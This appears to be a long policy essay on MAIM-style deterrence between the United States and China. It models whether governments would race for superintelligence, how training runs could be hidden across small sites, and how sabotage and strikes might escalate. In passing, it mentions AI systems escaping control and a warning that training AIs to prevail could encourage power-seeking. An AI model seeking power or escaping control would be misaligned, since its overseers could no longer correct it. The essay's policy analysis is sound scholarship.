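Internet communities are much further behind. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that their largest training runs had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest frontier models. These runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, but Epoch AI doubted that they would catch up this decade, mainly because the organisers would struggle to gather enough chips. A shortage of chips would limit a state less, because a government could buy or requisition them.

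### How much a state could hide

Rahman considers frontier-scale data centres impossible to hide because they use too much power and space. Keeping the address secret doesn't help for long. In April 2026, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of what they said was the Stargate UAE construction site. The location was not publicly known, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed it to Reuters.

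Heat and electricity use might not reveal a project split across very small sites. Rahman modelled a developer that limits each site to the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and connects the sites over ordinary internet lines. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, each site draws about 22 kilowatts, which would not stand out in a commercial building. The table gives his estimates, with compute in units of 10²⁵ operations.

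| Run to match | Compute | Small sites needed | Hardware cost | Compute for an equally good model at one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 | 101 | $91 million | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 | 2,880 | $2.3 billion | 1.9 |
| No specific model | 10 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 |

The last column is lower because small sites lack the memory to train the best model possible with that much compute, so they train a smaller one for too long. The fourth row costs about 64% more than the third but provides only about 10% more useful compute. Under these restrictions, a hidden project would therefore get little more than the compute used for GPT-4, or a third of that used for GPT-5. The figures extrapolate from smaller experiments, and Rahman says his assumptions are typically pessimistic about performance at larger scales.

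A government hiding from a foreign rival could probably do better than this. The 16-chip limit comes from a proposed registration rule, and Rahman assumes a regulator that can inspect suspicious buildings, which a foreign intelligence service usually can't do. A hundred 10-megawatt sites would together use a gigawatt, and each could pass for an ordinary commercial data centre. With about 7,000 chips at each site, memory would be much less of a problem.

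The chips would be harder to hide. A hundred such sites would need about 700,000, or between 4% and 5% of the 15.7 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide in December 2025. The United States could take them from its companies' existing stock. China has roughly a tenth of the world's compute, so it would need to use between a third and a half of its chips.

Many technicians and researchers would also know part of the secret. Rahman recommends encouraging whistleblowers, tracking chips, examining companies' accounts and setting lower registration thresholds. But he warns that finding one small site might not prove that it belonged to a larger training run.

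Rahman's estimates cover pre-training, which requires the most communication. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks, are easier to disperse. In INTELLECT-2, the largest such project that Epoch AI found, more than 800 machines generated practice attempts for a model to learn from. A state that already had a strong base model could therefore disperse the rest of its work more easily, including much of an intelligence recursion.

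Better algorithms will also make projects easier to hide. Suppose that improvements in software and chips halve the power needed for a given level of ability every year. A project that needs a gigawatt now would need 10 megawatts in about 6.6 years (log₂(1,000/10)) and would then fit into one of the hundred sites.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that deterrence is unlikely to halt AI progress permanently, since developers will eventually be able to pass the current frontier without large data centres. If open projects kept advancing, a small hidden one would still be behind them. But if MAIM held everyone at the same level, the regime would become harder to enforce over time, because a hidden project would need less equipment each year to break out.

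### Deliberate vulnerability

Hendrycks and colleagues want a formal agreement against fortifying AI projects, because even rumours of hardening could make rivals fear a bid for dominance. A bunker could plausibly raise that fear, because a company interested only in profit would have little reason to spend years building one.

But a state may have other reasons for taking the same precautions. The UAE fears Iranian drones, and a mountain site built to withstand them would also be harder for China to attack. Companies have commercial reasons to train across several sites, because getting enough electricity in one place is difficult and hardware often fails. A rival might not be able to tell these precautions from preparation for a recursion. Inspectors could verify an agreement banning bunkers, since construction is slow and visible, but they would struggle to enforce one banning distributed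 training, which depends largely on software.

Critics also object that a project vulnerable to sabotage is vulnerable to theft too, since an intruder who can alter a training run can often copy the model weights. Delaney points out that a country which can steal weights late in a recursion may never fall far enough behind to need to attack, although China might have too few chips to make full use of the stolen weights. Theft could therefore make an attack less likely, but only by letting China benefit from American research.

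It is hard to imagine a government openly accepting such weak security. It would have to tell its companies to leave their most valuable property exposed to a hostile intelligence service, and its armed forces to rely on models that service might have altered. Rivals have agreed to stay vulnerable before, in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but they gave up a defence that neither could make reliable. AI companies, however, need good computer security for their ordinary business.

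A state could compromise by leaving its data centres above ground and protecting the computers inside as well as it can. This would keep the model weights safer without visibly fortifying the site. But it would also remove the milder ways of stopping the project, which could leave a rival with only the threat of missiles, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear.

A rival with less skilled hackers might run out of covert options while a more skilled one still had several. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that cyberattacks have rarely had a large impact even in wars between countries that are good at them.

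Concealment would increase the danger. In their example, a state considers firing missiles at a data centre that it wrongly believes is training its opponent's most advanced AI, a mistake it might make because the opponent has begun to hide its work. A mistaken cyberattack might waste a few weeks of computing, but a mistaken missile strike could lead to nuclear war. They do not reject deterrence on these grounds, because they think an unrestrained race would also increase the risk of nuclear war and cannot say which risk is greater.

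Delaney's recommendations depend on whether a government prefers MAIM or an American race. If it prefers MAIM, he suggests that laboratories should not aim for SL5, the highest security level, so that rivals can see more and have an alternative to missiles. If it prefers the race, he suggests hardening data centres early and investing in distributed training. He also notes that hardening could take long enough for China to catch up, and that China could claim to have planted hidden flaws in American models whether or not it had. An American government that chose weaker security would accept a greater risk of theft in return for a lower risk of missile attack, and the companies that own the models would bear much of the loss.

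## Whether the threat would be believed and would deter

Sabotage and strikes could delay an AI project by weeks to a few years, but they probably could not stop a determined government from finishing one. The threat of attack might still persuade the government not to try. That depends on what its leaders believe about the attack, their rival's resolve and the value of superintelligence. They would have to decide before anyone had seen a superintelligence or a maiming attack on a frontier project.

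States would have trouble drawing and monitoring a red line. Even a perfect one would deter only if the threat met the remaining conditions in MIRI's essay: the target must believe that the deterrer can and will carry out the threat, stand to lose more than it would gain by crossing the line, and base its decision on those losses and gains.

### What a government would weigh

Suppose a government compares the expected value of racing for superintelligence with the value of holding back. It races if

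p[(1 − q)G − qH] − (1 − p)K − cP > R

where:

- p is the chance that its project survives sabotage, including the chance that nobody attacks
- q is the chance that it loses control of the finished AI
- G is the gain from a superintelligence that it controls
- H is the harm from one that it does not control
- K is the loss if sabotage disables the project
- c is the chance that a rival also punishes it, and P is the cost of that punishment
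- R is the value of holding back.

Both a capable rival and a willing one lower p, and the willing one also raises c. K and P are the threatened costs. Responsiveness means that leaders think in roughly these terms.

Suppose the gain is 100, the harm from lost control 200, the loss from a disabled project 10 and the value of holding back zero. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. If the chance of losing control is 10%, a project that survives sabotage is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70 on average. Without punishment, the government races if 70p − 10(1 − p) is above zero, where p is the chance it gives the project of surviving sabotage. Denial alone therefore deters it only if p is below 0.125, meaning it thinks sabotage is more than 87.5% likely to work.

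Suppose the project has a 30% chance of surviving, and the rival has a 50% chance of imposing a punishment that costs 20. The expected payoff from racing is 0.3 × 70 − 0.7 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 4, so the government races even though it expects to fail. If the chance of losing control is 20% instead, a surviving project is worth only 40, the expected payoff is −5, and the government holds back.

| Chance of losing control | Value of a surviving project | Government races under denial alone if p is above | With an expected punishment of 10, it races if p is above |
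|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 70 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 30% | 10 | 0.50 | Never races |
| 34% or more | Below zero | Never races | Never races |

Once the chance of losing control exceeds one third, the project is not worth pursuing even if nobody opposes it. Below that level, a government's view of its own engineers can matter as much as its view of its rival. At p = 0.3, raising the chance of losing control from 10% to 20% lowers the total by 9, nearly as much as the expected punishment.

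The gain is the hardest of these figures to defend. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If leaders believed him and halved the gain to 50, a project that survived sabotage would be worth 25 instead of 70, given a 10% chance of losing control. A 30% chance of survival would then barely justify the attempt, even without punishment.

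Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that winning the race to superintelligence would also carry a domestic risk. The few people who controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country, which would make a coup far more likely. An elected president might therefore value winning less than the country's generals or the company that built the AI would.

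### Holding back while a rival races

The example sets the value of holding back at zero, which assumes a government that stops is no worse off than before. That is reasonable only if its rival stops too. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20% chance China will build one. It considers that as bad as losing control, because either way it would be at another's mercy. A government that cares above all about survival therefore goes ahead, accepting a 10% chance of disaster to avoid a 20% chance.

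The same thing happens in the inequality. Suppose the rival has a 20% chance of succeeding, and its success would mean a loss of 100 for the government. R then falls from zero to −20. A government whose total for racing is −5 held back when R was zero, but now it races because −5 is better than −20.

This overstates the effect, because a government whose own project is out of action faces the same danger from its rival. K should therefore rise by 20 as well, which lowers the total to −19, only just better than −20. On these figures, the government races once it thinks its rival has more than about a 17% chance of succeeding.

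Under MAIM, unlike under a simple promise of restraint, a government that holds back can still sabotage its rival. If it expected sabotage to cut the rival's chance from 20% to 10%, it would hold back again. Weak sabotage therefore undermines deterrence by making racing more attractive and holding back more dangerous.

Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma: each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but would race if it expected the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for each side if both hold back, 2 for a side that races alone, 1 for each if both race, and 0 for a side that holds back alone. With these payoffs, a government should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is above about 11%. That would make cooperation fairly easy, but only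 because the payoff for mutual restraint is so much higher than the others.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use less favourable payoffs. After allowing for doubts about whether the winner could dominate the loser, they assign 3 to mutual restraint, 3 to racing alone, 1 to a mutual race and 0 to holding back alone. They ask readers to consider only the ranking, in which racing is never worse than holding back and is better if there is any chance that the rival will race. A threat of sabotage could change that. If it lowered the payoff of racing alone from 3 to 2 and left the rest unchanged, a government that thought its rival more than 50% likely to hold back would hold back too.

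Deterrence could therefore reduce, but not eliminate, the need for the two sides to trust each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a government that starts racing may convince its rival that mutual restraint is impossible, and so cause the race it was afraid of losing.

### Whether stopping costs as much as sabotage

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr objected that a state which halts its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys. In the inequality, this makes R equal to −K, so the government loses no more by racing and failing than by stopping. If it faces no punishment, it races however small its chance of success, as long as the AI would be worth having. With a 10% chance of losing control and a 1% chance of surviving sabotage, for instance, racing is worth −9.2 and stopping −10.

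The objection is correct if stopping means giving up the whole programme, but the red line Hendrycks favours would forbid only an intelligence recursion. A state that respected it would keep its data centres, consumer services and ordinary AI research. A maiming attack might destroy some of these and leave engineers suspicious of their own models, so holding back would be considerably better than being sabotaged. In the example where racing was worth 4, raising R from zero to 5 would be enough to make the government hold back.

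The objection is stronger against an early red line, such as a limit on chips or data centres, because a state gives up much more by complying, possibly most of its AI industry. But a rival might be more likely to stop a project at that stage, so p could be lower too.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a state set on superintelligence may choose a safer method if its rivals tie the threat to especially risky ones, such as a recursion. This could reduce the danger of losing control, but it would do less to preserve the balance of power. A state that reached superintelligence by a slower method could still dominate its rivals, so they would eventually have to threaten that method too.

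Abecassis doubts that delay alone would deter a state that thought the prize was world dominance. After an attack that only causes delay, the project is still likely to succeed eventually. If p is 0.9 and the chance of losing control is 10%, racing is worth 62 before any punishment, and losing some equipment would hardly change that.

But delay can also reduce the gain, because dominance comes from being far ahead. Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that China was about six months behind the United States. If that is right, a six-month delay might leave the United States with a superintelligence but no lead. With p at 0.9 and a 10% chance of losing control, the gain would have to fall from 100 to about 23 before delay alone deterred the government. With a 20% chance, it would have to fall to about 51.

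Narrowing the lead a little would therefore not be enough, but wiping it out might be. Abecassis is probably right if the leader is years ahead, and much less clearly right in a close race. The leader could also sabotage its rival in return. If both lost six months, the lead and the prize would be as large as before.

### Threats of punishment between nuclear powers

If denial is too weak, a state can also threaten punishment. Abecassis thinks MAIM would probably have to rely on threats to attack targets unrelated to AI or even start general hostilities. He warns that punishment would be much more dangerous than trying to make the project fail. He also considers using such threats to force a rival to accept inspections, but calls the idea unprecedented and expects states to resist the blackmail.

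In the example with a 30% chance of surviving sabotage and a 10% chance of losing control, racing is worth 14 before punishment. An economic embargo that did 20 in damage would deter the government only if it were more than 70% likely, while a nuclear war that did 1,000 in damage would have to be only just over 1.4% likely. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. The government doesn't have to believe that the other side would choose nuclear war, only that a crisis might get out of hand.

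But the rival making the threat would run the same risk of war. Suppose the project has an 80% chance of succeeding without sabotage, and its success would cost the rival 100. Sabotage that cut this chance to 30% would be worth 50 to the rival, so the rival would accept up to a 5% risk of a war costing it 1,000. Any risk between 1.4% and 5% would be high enough to deter the project and low enough for the rival to accept.

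Suppose instead that sabotage only cuts the chance of success from 80% to 70%. That reduction is worth 10 to the rival, so it would accept at most a 1% risk of nuclear war. But racing is now worth 46 before punishment, so deterring the project would take a risk of more than 4.6%. The threat of nuclear war can't make up for sabotage this weak, because the risk needed to deter the project is more than the rival would accept.

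A threat of denial, such as sabotaging a dangerous project, is easier to believe than a threat of punishment. If the warning fails, sabotage still sets the project back, while punishing the rival mostly worsens the conflict. A state may want to punish to keep its reputation for carrying out threats, but its leaders would have to value that reputation more than the cities they were putting at risk.

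Even sabotage might be hard to threaten credibly. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the target can deter the attack in turn. They say the first Trump administration declared in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might decide that American domination was a smaller risk than nuclear war, and if American leaders expected this, they could ignore the threat of sabotage.

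Existing norms also weaken the threat, because governments regard training an AI as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage, so the state that attacked would look like the aggressor. Delaney notes that this applies much less to cyberattacks, which governments already carry out against one another. He also observes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so American officials might mistake a genuine one for a bluff.

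Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looked harmless. But they recall that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might do so again if it could see an intelligence explosion under way in its rival's systems. The comparison is limited because Kennedy had photographs of the missiles in 1962 and could say exactly what he wanted the Soviets to remove. A government that detected an intelligence explosion would probably have to rely on secret and disputed intelligence, and it would be asking its rival to stop a kind of research.

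The best argument for believing the threat comes from Katzke and Futerman. A state that races because it expects a decisive military advantage should also expect its rivals to see that advantage as a threat to their existence. The larger the advantage it expects, the more seriously it should take their warnings. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that this may not hold if the rivals don't understand what is at stake, don't know about the project, or think they can win the race themselves. Mazarr finds that neither the US nor the Chinese government yet seems to expect a sudden strategic defeat, so leaders in either country could reasonably doubt that the other would risk carrying out its threat today.

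A threat of later punishment is also weaker because, as Mazarr and his colleagues pointed out, a side that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could prevent the attack. If success protects a state from punishment, the state risks punishment only if its project fails. In the original example, the expected punishment then falls from 10 to 7, and the value of racing rises from 4 to 7. For its threat to deter, the rival would have to act before the project succeeded, when its evidence would also be weaker.

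### Leaders who do not calculate

Few leaders choose by expected value. In the example where racing is worth 4, the government has a 27% chance of building a superintelligence that it controls, a 3% chance of building one that it doesn't, and a 70% chance of having its project wrecked. Abecassis, a critic of MAIM, concedes that a cautious leader might decline such a gamble even if its expected value were positive. A leader who gave losses twice the weight of gains would value racing at −19 in this example. Risk aversion is therefore one of the better arguments for MAIM.

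But caution can also push leaders towards racing, because holding back may look riskier if they expect a rival to win. Abecassis adds that private companies do most AGI development, so it continues if a president does nothing, while stopping it takes a visible decision that could cost the country its chance of winning. Wildeford and Delaney warn that opponents could call a deal with China surrender to blackmail, but also think fear of war could equally push the United States into a settlement it should refuse.

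Deterrence also depends on how content each side is with its present position. Abecassis thinks neither country is likely to accept possible inferiority, since China wants to equal or surpass the United States in science and technology, and the United States has reasons to use AI against a rising China. That fits poorly with a regime meant to preserve the balance of power. The RAND study of past deterrence found that strongly motivated states are the hardest to deter, and under MAIM both sides might think their survival was at stake.

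### Fear of losing control

A government that fears losing control of its own AI has a reason to hold back that doesn't depend on any rival's threat. Its rivals, and even its allies, have the same reason to interfere, but this fear adds more to the resolve of some states than others. The rival in the earlier example loses 100 if the project succeeds. If it also sees a 20% chance that the developers lose control, in which case it would lose 200, its expected harm rises from 100 to 120, and the risk of nuclear war it would accept rises only from 5% to 6%. An ally with no fear of domination would go from no expected harm to 40, and would accept a risk of up to 2%. Fear of losing control therefore makes the threat somewhat more believable when it comes from a rival that already fears domination, but it matters much more for countries that would otherwise have stood aside.

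Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects a large gain from superintelligence should share this fear. Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. But such fast growth would also leave the least time to develop ways of controlling the system. A government that raised its estimate of the gain should therefore also raise its estimate of the danger. It could avoid this conclusion only by believing that its engineers would learn to control the system in time, which a government in a race might well want to believe.

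Nobody can measure the chance of losing control. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. That indicates serious concern among experts, but it is weak evidence about the risk of a particular project, and deterrence depends on what political leaders think. In the earlier example, a leader who saw no danger would value racing at 13, while one who saw a 20% danger would value it at −5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that MAIM works only if the people in charge already believe in it. Those people would have to expect their rival to regard frontier AI as either extremely dangerous or a path to domination.

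American leaders' public statements suggest that they fear losing the race much more than losing control. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's later slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his promise that the United States will stay ahead of China. They also cite a September 2026 New York Times article whose headline has Trump saying that a smart president is all that is needed to rein in AI. Public slogans are not a reliable guide to what officials think in private, but foreign governments have to judge American intentions partly from such statements, which give them little reason to expect voluntary restraint.

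Evidence about China is thinner and more indirect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found no support in public rhetoric or investment for the view that China was racing to AGI. More than a year later, Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. But a country may hold back for reasons other than safety, such as a shortage of chips or doubt that superintelligence is possible. In April 2025, according to Chinese state media, Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and that it should be safe, reliable and controllable. In Chinese policy, "controllable" can also refer to controlling political content or limiting dependence on foreign suppliers, so his remarks are weak evidence that he fears AI escaping human control.

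Rendall and colleagues suspect that leaders who have seen no concrete evidence of superintelligence will dismiss it as science fiction. This would make a preventive war less likely, but it would also make governments careless about AI that acts against their wishes. Two sceptical governments would have little fear of each other's AI projects or their own, so MAIM would restrain neither until something changed their minds.

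The danger is greater if only one side is afraid. Suppose China's leaders think an American recursion would probably end in disaster, while American leaders think their companies have the problem under control. China would be more willing to attack, but the Americans would still see much to gain by going ahead. They might also dismiss China's warnings as an attempt to slow them down, since a government that only wanted time to catch up would give the same warnings, and a war could start because they did not believe a genuine threat.

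If the United States were the frightened side, it might slow down first. A Chinese government that did not share its fear could treat this as a chance to catch up. American leaders would then be in the position that Katzke and Futerman describe, and might resume a project they considered dangerous, because they thought China's would be worse. They could also sabotage the Chinese project, but since the United States was already ahead, China might assume that the talk of safety was a pretext.

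Delaney suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should make China more aware of the risks of racing. He also thinks making AI risks more salient to the American government would be useful whichever policy one prefers. Doing both would be safer than doing either alone, given what could happen if only one side is afraid. Warning officials that superintelligence could be uncontrollable gives them a reason to stop, but if they mainly learn that it could be all-powerful, they may decide to get it first.

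Deterrence could also change the risk of losing control of AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that states might train their AIs to prevail over a powerful adversary, which could encourage the power-seeking behaviour that makes AI hard to control. They also note that a slower pace would give researchers more time to find better methods of control, and they cannot say which effect would be larger. If this research cut the chance of losing control from 20% to 10%, the government in the original example would switch from holding back to racing. Its project would be safer, but its rivals would still have reason to fear being dominated, and they would need a stronger threat to stop it.

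## Escalation ladders and the incentive to strike first

A state whose threat fails to deter might quietly sabotage a training run, or it might bomb a data centre and start a war. Cold War strategists worked out how a conflict could grow from a small act into a large one, and when each side would want to strike first.

### Kahn's ladder and Schelling's climbers

In *On Escalation* (1965), the American strategist Herman Kahn described a ladder of 44 rungs, from an ostensible crisis to a "spasm" war in which both sides fire everything they have. Six thresholds divide the rungs into groups, and the best known separates conventional from nuclear war. Crossing a threshold is obvious to both sides and shows them that an earlier limit no longer holds. Kahn thought states could skip rungs. He wanted officials to see how many options lay between giving in and all-out war.

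Schelling was more interested in crises that get out of control. The risk of losing control gives his "threat that leaves something to chance" its force. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* describes two enemies in a room full of petrol, each holding matches. Neither would deliberately strike one, but each can raise the risk of a fire. Schelling's own example was two climbers roped together on a slope that gets steeper towards a cliff. One can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge, and neither knows exactly where they would slip.

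The ladder model assumes that a state can choose how far to escalate and stop there, whereas on Schelling's slope every step carries some risk of a war that nobody chose. If four successive attacks on an AI project each had an independent 3% chance of setting off an uncontrolled war, the total risk would be about 11%, but a government that considered only the next attack would see a 3% risk each time.

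### The rungs proposed for AI

Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of a five-rung escalation ladder. The acts in the table come from their example, while the signals and replies are inferences from how governments usually respond to similar acts.

| Rung | Examples | What it signals | Reply it invites | Threshold above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages | Interest in the project | Expulsions, criminal charges, better security | Interfering with the project |
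| Covert sabotage | Degrading training runs, making chips fail more often, stealing weights | Nothing until someone detects it, then a willingness to interfere | Covert sabotage in return | Damage that nobody could mistake for a fault |
| Overt cyberattack | Deleting code, disabling a data centre or its power plant | That the project is intolerable | Cyberattacks, sanctions | Physical force |
| Physical strike | Bombing a data centre or its power plant | Willingness to risk war | Strikes on the attacker's data centres or armed forces | Attacks on many sites, or threats to targets unrelated to AI |
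| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening other assets | Willingness to fight a war over AI | War | Use of nuclear weapons |

MIRI gives some reasons to climb gradually. The target gets a chance to back down, and the attacker finds out whether harsher measures are necessary. The attacker can also demonstrate its resolve a little at a time, which makes its later threats easier to believe. But an attacker that allowed three months each for covert sabotage, an overt cyberattack and a physical strike to work would use up nine months, perhaps half the time that a recursion needs to speed up progress tenfold.

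Some of the boundaries are also debatable. Hendrycks and colleagues put the theft of model weights on the same rung as covert sabotage, although many governments would call it espionage because the owner still has its copy. The line between cyberattacks and physical strikes depends on the weapon, not the damage. A cyberattack that wrecked a power plant could kill more people than a drone that hit an empty data centre, but it would be on a lower rung.

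### Whether a published ladder prevents misreading

A state can publish an escalation ladder to show its rivals how it ranks hostile acts. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to prevent needless escalation. However, the victim of an attack decides how to respond, and it may rank hostile acts differently.

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, discuss several ways that the race could lead to war. In his essay for the volume, Karl Mueller distinguishes attacks by how extreme they are and how easily the victim can attribute them. A single ladder cannot rank acts on both scales. He also lists assassination as a possible means of attack, though it does not appear on the example ladder. Secretly killing one researcher would be easier to deny than shutting down a data centre for a day, but many governments would consider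 it much worse.

AI sites also serve the economy and the armed forces. Suppose China disabled an American data centre that hosted both AI research and military intelligence software. American officers might not know whether China wanted to slow a recursion or to blind them before an invasion of Taiwan. China could say the attack was limited, but it would say the same if it were preparing an invasion. Mueller points out that in a war over Taiwan, either country might also attack the other's AI sector for reasons unrelated to AI progress, and the attack could be mistaken for an attempt to slow that progress.

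James Fearon, in the same volume, argues that a side that fears hackers are inside its military systems can't tell whether a failure is a fault or an attack. He thinks this could make war slightly less likely if both sides have the same doubts, because neither would trust its own systems enough to start a complicated operation. It could be dangerous if only one side is affected, since that side might use its weapons before it loses more of them.

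A published ladder would probably help most at the threshold of physical force, because both sides would recognise a missile strike. It would help least with covert sabotage, which MAIM's proponents expect to make up much of the activity. Even if both sides had discussed the ladder, it could not establish the purpose of an attack.

### Preventive war as a commitment problem

An escalation ladder may limit a conflict once it has begun, but crisis stability depends on whether either side gains by striking first. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* calls a situation stable when two sides that want to avoid war feel no pressure to strike pre-emptively, even during a crisis. War is still possible, but only if someone deliberately chooses it.

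An AI race can create pressure to strike first even between governments that both prefer peace. War is expensive, so both would normally do better to agree on something close to the result they expect from fighting. Suppose the leader in AI now has 55% of whatever is in dispute, such as influence over trade and territory, and the follower has 45%. The leader could offer to keep this division permanently. But with superintelligence it might be able to take nearly everything, and nobody could make it keep its promise, so the follower has little reason to rely on the offer even if the leader means it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and Fearon made it one of the standard explanations of war in a 1995 article.

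Suppose the follower expects only 5% after the leader's breakthrough, and that striking would lose it 15 percentage points but certainly prevent the breakthrough. Striking is then worth 45 − 15 = 30. If p is the chance of a breakthrough, waiting is worth 45(1 − p) + 5p = 45 − 40p. The follower prefers to strike when 30 > 45 − 40p, or when p is above 37.5%. It could therefore attack even if it thought the breakthrough would probably not happen.

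In general, the follower strikes when

p > C / [s(N − L)]

where N is its share now, L is its share after a breakthrough, C is the cost of striking and s is the chance that the strike works.

| Change to the example | The follower strikes if p is above |
|---|---|
| None | 37.5% |
| The strike works only 60% of the time | 62.5% |
| A breakthrough would leave the follower with 25% | 75% |
| The strike costs only 5% | 12.5% |
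| The strike costs 40% or more | Never strikes |

Strikes that only delay the leader have a low s, and the follower in the original example would never strike if s were below 37.5%. Mild sabotage also has a low chance of working, but the follower would lose much less by trying it. If the attempt meant a 2% loss and worked a fifth of the time, it would be worth making once p was above 25%. A follower would therefore have reason to start low on the ladder well before it would consider a missile strike.

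Hendrycks and colleagues' advice to build data centres far from cities would save lives in an attack, but making an attack less harmful can also make it more likely. Mueller notes that a state can do the opposite and place likely targets near civilians, so that an attack looks more likely to escalate, though few governments would want to defend that policy in public.

The share a follower would keep after a breakthrough is the most disputed figure. If Fearon is right that nuclear forces could survive superintelligence, that share would be fairly high. A state could not fully test a plan to destroy another's nuclear forces, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or deliver bombs without missiles. If the follower's nuclear weapons guaranteed it 30% whatever happened, it would never strike in this example, because it could lose no more from a breakthrough than from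 the strike.

Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe, so a country trailing in AI might attack to prevent a disarming strike that was technically impossible. He advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces, but recognises that its companies have strong reasons to oversell it because doing so attracts investment. A foreign government that believed these companies might expect a breakthrough to leave it with almost nothing.

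RAND's rideout strategy recommends more resilient AI projects and better defences against AI-enabled weapons. Both would raise the threshold for a strike, because resilience makes a strike less likely to work and better defences reduce what a country loses if its rival has a breakthrough first.

### Uncertainty, warning time and the pace of progress

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* suggests that uncertainty about how large or how near the danger is could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks. A government that considers only average outcomes would treat an uncertain probability estimate of 40% the same as a well-founded one, but the difference matters when the government can learn more by waiting.

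Suppose the follower thinks the chance of a breakthrough is either 20% or 80%, each equally likely, and that a few more months of spying would show which. Striking now is worth 30. If the follower waits and finds that the chance is 20%, it can leave the leader alone, which is worth 37. If it finds the chance is 80%, it can still strike and get 30. Waiting is then worth 33.5 on average, so the follower should wait. But if it can no longer strike once it has its answer, waiting is worth only 25.

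A short warning time makes the follower more likely to lose its chance. The next table keeps the two possible values of 20% and 80% but varies how likely the follower thinks each is, which changes its overall estimate.

| Chance of losing the opportunity while waiting | The follower strikes now if its overall estimate is above |
|---|---|
| 20% | 60% |
| 50% | 47% |
| 100% | 37.5% |

If the follower did not risk losing the opportunity to strike, it would wait unless it was already certain that the chance was 80%. The original 37.5% threshold therefore applies to a government that thinks it must strike now or never, and a government with more time should demand stronger evidence.

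Faster progress leaves less time to wait and makes the breakthrough itself more likely in any given period. If the chance of a breakthrough is 2% a month, it is about 22% over a year. At 4% a month it is 39%, which is enough to take a now-or-never follower past the original threshold. A fast recursion could also widen the gap between the two countries, so the follower would expect to lose more.

Sarah Kreps, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that a faster and more transparent race to AGI could improve stability. She thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI in which neither side knows what the other can do, and that such a race could shorten it. Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that speed is the problem, because competition makes companies and countries cut corners on safety and security.

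Kreps's argument works only if the monthly risk of attack rises by a smaller factor than the length of the race falls. A two-year race with a 1% monthly risk has a total risk of about 21%, and a six-month race with a 4% monthly risk has a total risk of about 22%. The argument also depends on the race being transparent, and the volume's editors ask whether competition would make transparency less likely. A government that thinks it is about to win has little reason to show its rival how close it is.

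### What the leader gains by moving first

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure AGI's advantages for themselves as well as to deny them to rivals. The state leading the race may also have reasons to act early, either by rushing to develop AGI or by attacking.

In the example, the leader has 55% now and would have 95% after a breakthrough. Suppose a sprint lowers the leader's figure by 5 percentage points, because it takes chips away from other uses, and an attack by the follower lowers it by another 15. The leader ends up with 90% if it finishes the sprint in time and 35% if the follower stops it. If the leader believes the follower won't attack as long as it holds back, it expects to keep 55% by doing so. It therefore sprints only if it thinks it has more than a 36% chance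 of finishing before an attack.

If the leader expects an attack whatever it does, holding back is worth only 40, so it sprints once its chance of finishing is above 9%. The follower's preparations for an attack could therefore cause the sprint it fears. Schelling called a similar problem with nuclear weapons the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Even if neither side wants to attack, each worries that the other will attack out of the same worry.

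The leader could also strike first at the missiles or hacking units that threaten its project, and Mueller treats this as a possible form of self-protection. If the leader lost 10% by doing so, striking would be worthwhile once it thought an attack on its project was more than two-thirds likely. But attacking the armed forces of a nuclear power would probably do the leader far more harm than losing some data centres, so it has more reason to sprint than to strike. Mueller notes that a state with AGI might also attack to keep anyone else from getting it.

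A follower would have almost no reason to strike if it planned to steal or copy the technology and put it to better use, as Mueller suggests China might. It would expect a share not much below 45% after the breakthrough.

### The argument that MAIM has no stable equilibrium

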